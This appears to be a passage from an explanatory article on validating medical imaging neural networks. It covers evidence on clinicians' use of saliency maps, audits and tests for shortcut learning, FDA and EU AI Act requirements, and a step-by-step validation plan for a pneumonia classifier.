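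| What the neurosurgeons saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scan only | 82.5% |
| Scan and prediction | 87.7% |
| Scan, prediction and SmoothGrad map | 88.5% |

Accuracy rose by 6 points, of which 5.2 came from the prediction. The map added the other 0.8, which was not statistically significant. When the neurosurgeons changed a decision because of the map, the change was wrong 31 per cent of the time. The figure of 23 out of 34 therefore includes at least one study in which the AI system helped but the map made no clear difference, so it doesn't show that explanations improved diagnosis in 23 studies.

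Other careful studies had similar results. Sixteen orthopaedists did no better when researchers added saliency maps to a network's predictions. Ud Din and colleagues describe only one study as a real-time deployment of this kind. In it, 45 emergency physicians saw predictions with Grad-CAM maps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19. The network was accurate, but the physicians didn't change their diagnoses. Maps that physicians don't act on can do little harm, but they also can't protect patients when a network relies on a shortcut.

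The evidence also calls for caution because the 51 studies in the review had a median of ten clinicians each, and Ud Din and colleagues rate only eight as having a low risk of bias. Many asked clinicians for their opinion of the maps without testing their decisions. Opinions are a weak substitute for such tests. In a study of 27 ophthalmologists, participants often overestimated how well they understood the explanations.

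### When the network is wrong

Greater trust in a network is an improvement only if the network is reliable. Suppose a doctor is right in 80 of 100 cases and a network is right in 90. If an explanation persuades the doctor to accept every prediction, the doctor's accuracy rises to 90 per cent, and a study would report a success. But the doctor now catches none of the network's errors. If the network relies on a tag and is right in only 60 of 100 cases at the next hospital, a doctor who still accepts every prediction will also be right in only 60.

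A study therefore has to include wrong predictions and report them separately, but few do. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* deliberately used only cases in which the advice was correct, which it acknowledges as a limitation. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites a review that found 37 studies of explainable AI for skin cancer, only three of which tested how explanations affected people's performance or confidence.

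Of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 11 considered whether explanations make clinicians more or less likely to accept errors, and only six explicitly tested this. Two of the six found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

The two positive results came from designs other than an ordinary heatmap. One showed clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed them similar earlier cases. Both make a doctor compare alternatives, whereas a heatmap encourages the doctor to agree or disagree with a single answer.

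The harmful results came from more familiar kinds of explanation. In one study, ten clinicians who saw explanations that included SHAP followed the system's advice 86 per cent of the time even on cases chosen because the system misclassified them. In the other, 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer became less accurate as the system gave them more detail, such as maps of the tumour's location. In the study with mixed results, example images and named features made clinicians more confident in the system's predictions, whether right or wrong.

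Better attribution methods might not solve this problem. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical scores reduced the radiologists' reliance on incorrect suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues left this experiment out of their main count because people had designed the explanations by hand, but that also means the flaws of gradient methods can't explain the result. In a separate experiment that tracked eye movements, physicians paid no more attention to saliency explanations when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

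Explanations of tabular data can have a similar effect. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that 41 medical practitioners who worked with chemotherapy prescriptions were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations didn't help them identify incorrect recommendations.

These experiments differ from the engineer's problem. A doctor can catch a single misclassified case by reading that X-ray carefully. A shortcut produces the same kind of error repeatedly, so a doctor who kept seeing a bright tag on wrongly diagnosed knees might eventually notice the pattern. The 200 people who judged dog-breed networks did face a planted shortcut, and the maps made them hesitate, but they weren't clinicians diagnosing patients. To find out whether maps would help radiologists, researchers would have to show them a sound network and one that relies on the tag, without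 saying which is which, and count how often they reject each.

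## What else should be tested before clinicians rely on the network?

Clinicians often accept a network's mistakes, whether or not they see an attribution map, so someone has to check the network for shortcuts before clinicians use it. Much of the best evidence of shortcuts comes from tests that don't involve maps. An engineer can look for artifacts in the training data that the network could use as shortcuts, and can measure how the network performs on patients for whom a shortcut would give the wrong answer.

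### Auditing the data

An artifact can become a shortcut only if it helps predict the label and the network can detect it in the image. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) introduces G-AUDIT, a method that scores every recorded attribute of a dataset, such as the patient's age or the make of the scanner, on both conditions.

The first score, utility, is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y:

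utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, measured in bits, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains after learning the attribute. In a dataset of 100 arthritic and 100 healthy knees, H(Y) is 1 bit. If the X-rays of 90 arthritic knees and 10 healthy ones have a hospital tag, knowing whether an X-ray has a tag leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the utility is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. If the tag is equally common in both groups, the utility is 0. G-AUDIT also adjusts the score for the number of categories.

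To measure the second score, detectability, Drenkow and colleagues train a separate network to predict the attribute from the image and compare its predictions with the true values. If the tag usually appears with arthritis, this network could predict the tag from the narrowed joint alone. Where the disease affects the image, they therefore train one predictor on the sick patients and another on the healthy ones, so that neither can predict the attribute from whether the patient has the disease.

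They applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, with the task of telling malignant lesions from benign ones:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

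The year and the dimensions of the image have nothing to do with cancer, but they can reveal the camera or the clinic. Drenkow and colleagues resized and cropped all the images to the same resolution before the audit, so the predictors must have picked up traces of the original size or of something correlated with it. An attribution map would be little help with such a diffuse cue. Skin colour was fairly detectable but had no utility, so using it would not have helped a network on this dataset.

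Even a utility of 0.05 could matter if the artifact's association with the label changes. Drenkow and colleagues measured the effect by adding an artificial, fully detectable artifact with a chosen utility to the training images, then testing the networks on images where they had reversed its association with the label. The AUROC fell by about 0.2 at the utilities of the top skin attributes. This is a rough upper limit, since few real artifacts are always detectable and their association with the label rarely reverses completely at another hospital.

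An expert has to judge whether a high-ranking attribute is an artifact, because a real sign of disease is also useful and detectable. The audit also covers only recorded attributes. Drenkow and colleagues write that G-AUDIT would automatically detect problems such as chest drains, which earlier researchers found by inspection, but it could do so only if the dataset labels which X-rays show a drain. G-AUDIT's forerunner, *Data AUDIT* (2023), reliably identified artifacts that people could barely see, which suggests that the harder part is getting a suspect attribute recorded.

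### What a network encodes and what it uses

The audit identifies shortcuts that a network could learn, but a trained network may not use them. Its internal features may encode an attribute, such as recorded race, that its final layer ignores.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) show in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* how misleading encoding can be. They trained networks to detect effusion in chest X-rays. A new final layer could use these networks' features to estimate a patient's age with an average error of 11.9 years. Always guessing the average age gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained to estimate age had an error of 6.4 years.

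To test whether the age information mattered, they gave the networks a second output that predicted age. They trained 125 networks, with rewards or penalties of different sizes for keeping age information. They then checked whether networks with more age information were also less fair, meaning their error rates varied more with the patient's age.

| Training data | Correlation between error in estimating age and unfairness |
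|---|---|
| Original | −0.22 |
| Biased, so that patients with effusion were 11 years older on average | −0.67 |
| Balanced by age | 0.12 (not significant) |

A negative value means that networks with more age information were less fair, which Brown and colleagues take as a sign of a shortcut. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance differed by about 1.6 per cent per decade of age in those trained on balanced data and by 47 per cent in those trained on biased data. An auditor could have learned almost nothing about this difference from how much age information a network contained. The biased networks also had a slightly higher AUROC (0.901 against 0.882), so judging by overall performance would have favoured them.

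Brown and colleagues also tested a network for skin conditions. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others. The network encoded age strongly and missed more acne in older patients, but the correlation, −0.177, wasn't significant, so they conclude that a shortcut wasn't the cause. That conclusion seems too firm, because the acne result is weaker evidence against a weak shortcut than against a strong one, and they count −0.224 as a shortcut in the original effusion data.

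The test also evaluates a training method by retraining the network many times, so a hospital that has bought one finished network can't run it. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) proposes a check on the finished network. The network's final layer multiplies the features by a list of weights. The researchers train a second final layer on the same features to predict something else, such as the scanner, and calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists of weights. A value far from 0 suggests that both predictions use the same features.

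They tried this on a network that recognises which part of a fetus an ultrasound image shows. The scanner was easy to predict from the network's features, with an AUROC of 0.91, but the similarity between the weights was close to 0. When they selected the training images so that most images of each body part came from a single scanner, the similarity rose, especially in networks trained to predict the body part and the scanner together. In a network that predicts premature birth, the similarity was moderate for the length of the cervix, a recognised sign of risk, and weak for the scanner.

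The researchers acknowledge that the method assumes a linear final layer and can't show which prediction depends on which. But they also present it as a definitive test of whether a network uses a signal, and the earlier example with the bone and the empty strip shows why it isn't. The bone's brightness was the diagnosis plus the exposure, Y + S, and the strip's was the exposure alone, S. Weights of 0 on the bone and 1 on the strip therefore give the exposure from the strip alone.

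| Network | Weights | Similarity to (0, 1) | Does exposure change the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts the strip from the bone | (1, −1) | −0.71 | No |
| Uses only the bone | (1, 0) | 0 | Yes |

The check would raise a false alarm about the first network and clear the second. Before comparing the weights, the method drops directions in which the features hardly vary, but that makes no difference here. A similarity score can therefore justify running an intervention but can't replace one. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for medical image features, includes several kinds of shortcut test, so an engineer can at least see where the results differ.

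### Testing within groups of patients

A simpler test is to hold the suspected shortcut constant. In 2026, Dawood, Minhas and colleagues published a study of networks that predict biomarkers, such as gene mutations, from microscope images of tumours. The study covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026).

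One of their concerns was the BRAF gene, whose mutations often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), another feature of some tumours. A network could therefore predict BRAF mutations by detecting MSI. Suppose that 100 of 200 tumours have MSI, and that BRAF is mutated in 80 of those and in 20 of the others. A network that detects only MSI will be right about BRAF 80 per cent of the time, with an AUROC of 0.80. But it gives the same answer for every tumour with MSI, so within that group its AUROC is 0.5. A map might well highlight tumour tissue and look sensible whether the network detects the effects of BRAF mutations or only MSI.

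Accuracy fell substantially when researchers tested networks only on high-grade breast cancers, or only on tumours with MSI, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology*. A drop can also occur without shortcut learning, since high-grade tumours may resemble each other more and be harder to tell apart by any method. It would help to know how well pathologists do on the same subgroup.

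The team also compared the networks with tumour grade, which pathologists already record. For certain biomarkers, the networks' accuracy scores were just over 80 per cent, while grade alone gave around 75. A hospital that already knows the grade would therefore gain little from the networks, although this doesn't prove that they were using the grade. Minhas calls the study a wake-up call, not a condemnation, and the team still sees uses for such networks in research and in deciding which patients to test first.

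### New hospitals and new patients

An external test uses data from hospitals, scanners or periods that were not used in training. It exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut's association with the disease is different there, and some shortcuts, such as chest tubes, are associated with the disease almost everywhere. The choice of hospital therefore matters more than the number. If an audit flags the scanner because sick patients get portable X-rays, testing at one hospital that uses the same machine for everybody would reveal much more than testing at five more hospitals that also use portable machines for sick patients.

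A prospective test runs the network on patients as they arrive, usually without showing the results to their doctors at first. Existing collections of images tend to leave out difficult cases, such as blurred X-rays and patients whose diagnosis stayed unclear, and they may include X-rays taken after treatment began. A prospective test includes these difficult cases and uses images taken when a doctor would need the prediction.

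A good test also has a realistic share of sick patients. Suppose a network detects 90 per cent of pneumonias and correctly clears 90 per cent of other patients. If half the patients in a test have pneumonia, 90 per cent of the network's alarms are right. In a clinic where 5 per cent have pneumonia, the same network would produce 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones per 1,000 patients, so only 32 per cent of the alarms would be right.

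### Is good performance enough?

If a network passes all these tests, it isn't obvious that anyone needs to know how it works. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to make individual decisions safer. They recommend thorough internal and external validation as a more direct way to achieve the same goals, and they warn against making explanations a condition of clinical use. Similarly, doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades without a settled account of how it relieves pain, because they had good evidence that it did.

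The evidence on attribution maps mostly supports them, but a hospital that had to choose between attractive heatmaps and a good external test should choose the test.

The comparison with drugs is weaker than it looks, because a paracetamol tablet is the same at every hospital, while a network's input changes whenever a hospital buys a scanner or updates its software. Validation covers only the conditions that the testers sampled, and knowing which features a network relies on helps them predict where it will fail outside those conditions. They can test for reliance on a feature without an attribution map, for example by pasting a tag into an X-ray. This is a performance test, and it can reveal a dependence that data from the available hospitals would not have exposed. The sensible reading of Ghassemi and colleagues' position is that validation should include such tests.

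### What regulators ask for

Regulators have so far emphasised testing more than explanation. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) exempts some software that advises doctors from its rules for medical devices. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for this exemption, according to Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*, so adding an attribution map to a pneumonia classifier won't exempt it.

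The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) sets out what companies should submit for approval. It is non-binding, and the FDA still listed it as a draft in July 2026. The FDA warns about confounding when all the diseased cases come from one instrument, or when melanoma photographs include a ruler, and notes that the error is hard to spot if the test data share the flaw. In general, the FDA wants the test data to come from different sites than the development data, and it wants the company to keep the test data away from the developers.

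The draft also lists what a public summary of a device should contain, including the type of model, its limitations, the datasets, the statistical confidence of its predictions and any plan for updates. The list does not include attribution maps. The FDA and the Canadian and British regulators have published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, whose principles say that companies should communicate a device's intended use, development and performance, and its logic "when available". MedTech Intelligence's *If Your AI Can’t Explain Itself, Can FDA Authorize It?* notes that the FDA has no separate guidance on explainability.

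In August 2026, the FDA issued a discussion paper on devices based on generative AI, which would include many vision-language models. It suggests a "competency assessment" consisting of benchmark tests and clinical confirmation, followed by monitoring. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the discussion paper sets no policy.

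The European Union's AI Act requires more on paper. High-risk systems need representative data, a check for bias, a stated level of accuracy and human oversight. They must also be transparent enough for users to interpret the output, and their instructions must describe, where applicable, any features that help explain it. The Act doesn't prescribe an explanation method.

These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. Pala (2026), in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*, reports that the EU has delayed them until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. That is a year later than previously planned, partly because the technical standards weren't ready, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026). The duties will add to existing medical device law, though Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) describes a mechanism for reducing the overlap. Raposo (2026),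 in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and says that the EU has mainly gained time.

An attribution map doesn't count as proof that a network uses real signals under either the FDA's list for public summaries or the Act's duties. A company may include maps to help doctors interpret a result, but a hospital shouldn't assume that approval means anyone has checked what the maps show.

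### A plan for a pneumonia classifier

Suppose a hospital group wants to use a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. The plan below goes beyond what either regulator asks for, and its numerical limits are illustrative. The group should set its own limits before it sees any results, because a bad result is easy to excuse afterwards.

| Step | Error it catches | Result that should stop deployment |
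|---|---|---|
| List suspected artifacts | Nobody tests a cue because nobody thought of it | The supplier can't say which hospitals, scanners and years the training images came from |
| Audit the data | An artifact gives away the diagnosis in both the training and the test data | No test data exist in which the artifact and pneumonia come apart |
| Check the map method | Maps follow the image and not the network | Maps barely change when the final layers are random, but the product still shows them as reasons |
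| Plant an artifact | The group's own checks would miss a shortcut | The checks clear a network that is known to rely on the artifact |
| Intervene | The network relies on a specific artifact | An edit changes the diagnosis in more than 1 per cent of patients, beyond what a random patch does |
| Test by subgroup and hospital | A good average hides a group for whom the network fails | Sensitivity could plausibly be below 80 per cent in a major group or at any hospital |
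| Run a reader study | Doctors follow a faulty network | Doctors miss more pneumonias with a faulty network than with no network |
| Monitor use | The network fails after a change in scanners, software or patients | An alarm limit is crossed and nobody can explain why |

The list of attributes to test should start with artifacts from earlier cases, such as side markers, tubes, wires, image borders, the scanner's make and the department. Radiographers should add to it, because they know which patients get a portable X-ray and which machine prints its own text. If an attribute wasn't recorded, two people can label it in a sample of several hundred images. Use of a portable X-ray may then rank highest in the audit. Sicker patients get portable X-rays more often, so a doctor has to decide whether the network may use that information. Most doctors would probably say no if the X-ray is supposed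 to provide independent evidence.

Planting an artifact can show whether the people checking the network are able to detect that it relies on one. The developer trains ten networks on the group's images. In five of the training sets, a small new marker appears mainly on X-rays with pneumonia, and in the other five it appears equally often on X-rays with and without pneumonia. The developer confirms by intervention that the first five networks rely on the marker and the others don't, then gives all ten to a team that knows only that five are faulty. There are 252 ways to pick five networks out of ten, so the team is very unlikely to find the right five by guessing. The group should repeat the exercise with a slight blur, because a procedure that depends on attribution maps may find the marker and miss the blur.

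For the intervention, the team adds and removes each artifact it can edit cleanly, with random patches as a control. If the diagnosis doesn't change in any of 300 patients, the true rate of changed diagnoses could still be as high as about 1 per cent, since the upper 95 per cent confidence limit after no events in n patients is roughly 3/n. The team can't edit an X-ray to change which scanner took it, but it could compare X-rays of the same patients from two machines, or match patients with and without pneumonia by scanner, as researchers did for hip fractures.

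The subgroup tests should focus on patients who break the expected pattern, such as those with pneumonia who could stand for a normal X-ray and those without it who needed a portable one. These subgroups are often small. If the network finds 27 of 30 pneumonias in one, its sensitivity is 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about 74 to 97, so the result doesn't meet the limit in the table. The team would have to collect more cases before going ahead. It should also fit a simple model that predicts pneumonia from the patient's age, the department and the type of X-ray, without the image. If that model does nearly as well as the network, there is little reason to buy the network.

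The reader study comes after these tests because no set of checks is complete. Doctors read the same X-rays without a network, with the real network and with one of the faulty ones, in random order and without knowing which network they have. They should use each network both with and without maps. The researchers report the results for wrong predictions separately. If doctors reject the faulty network more often when they see maps, but don't reject the real one more often, the maps are worth including in the product. Otherwise, the group can leave them out.

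Monitoring begins on the first day of use with the share of X-rays that the network flags, because confirmed diagnoses may take weeks. Suppose one scanner produces 500 X-rays a week and the network normally flags 60 of them (12 per cent). The standard deviation from chance alone is about 7, so a count outside 38 to 82, about three standard deviations either side of 60, should trigger a review. If the count jumps to 95 at every hospital in January, the cause may be influenza. If it jumps on one scanner the week after a software update, the group should switch the network off for that scanner and repeat the intervention and subgroup tests on its images.
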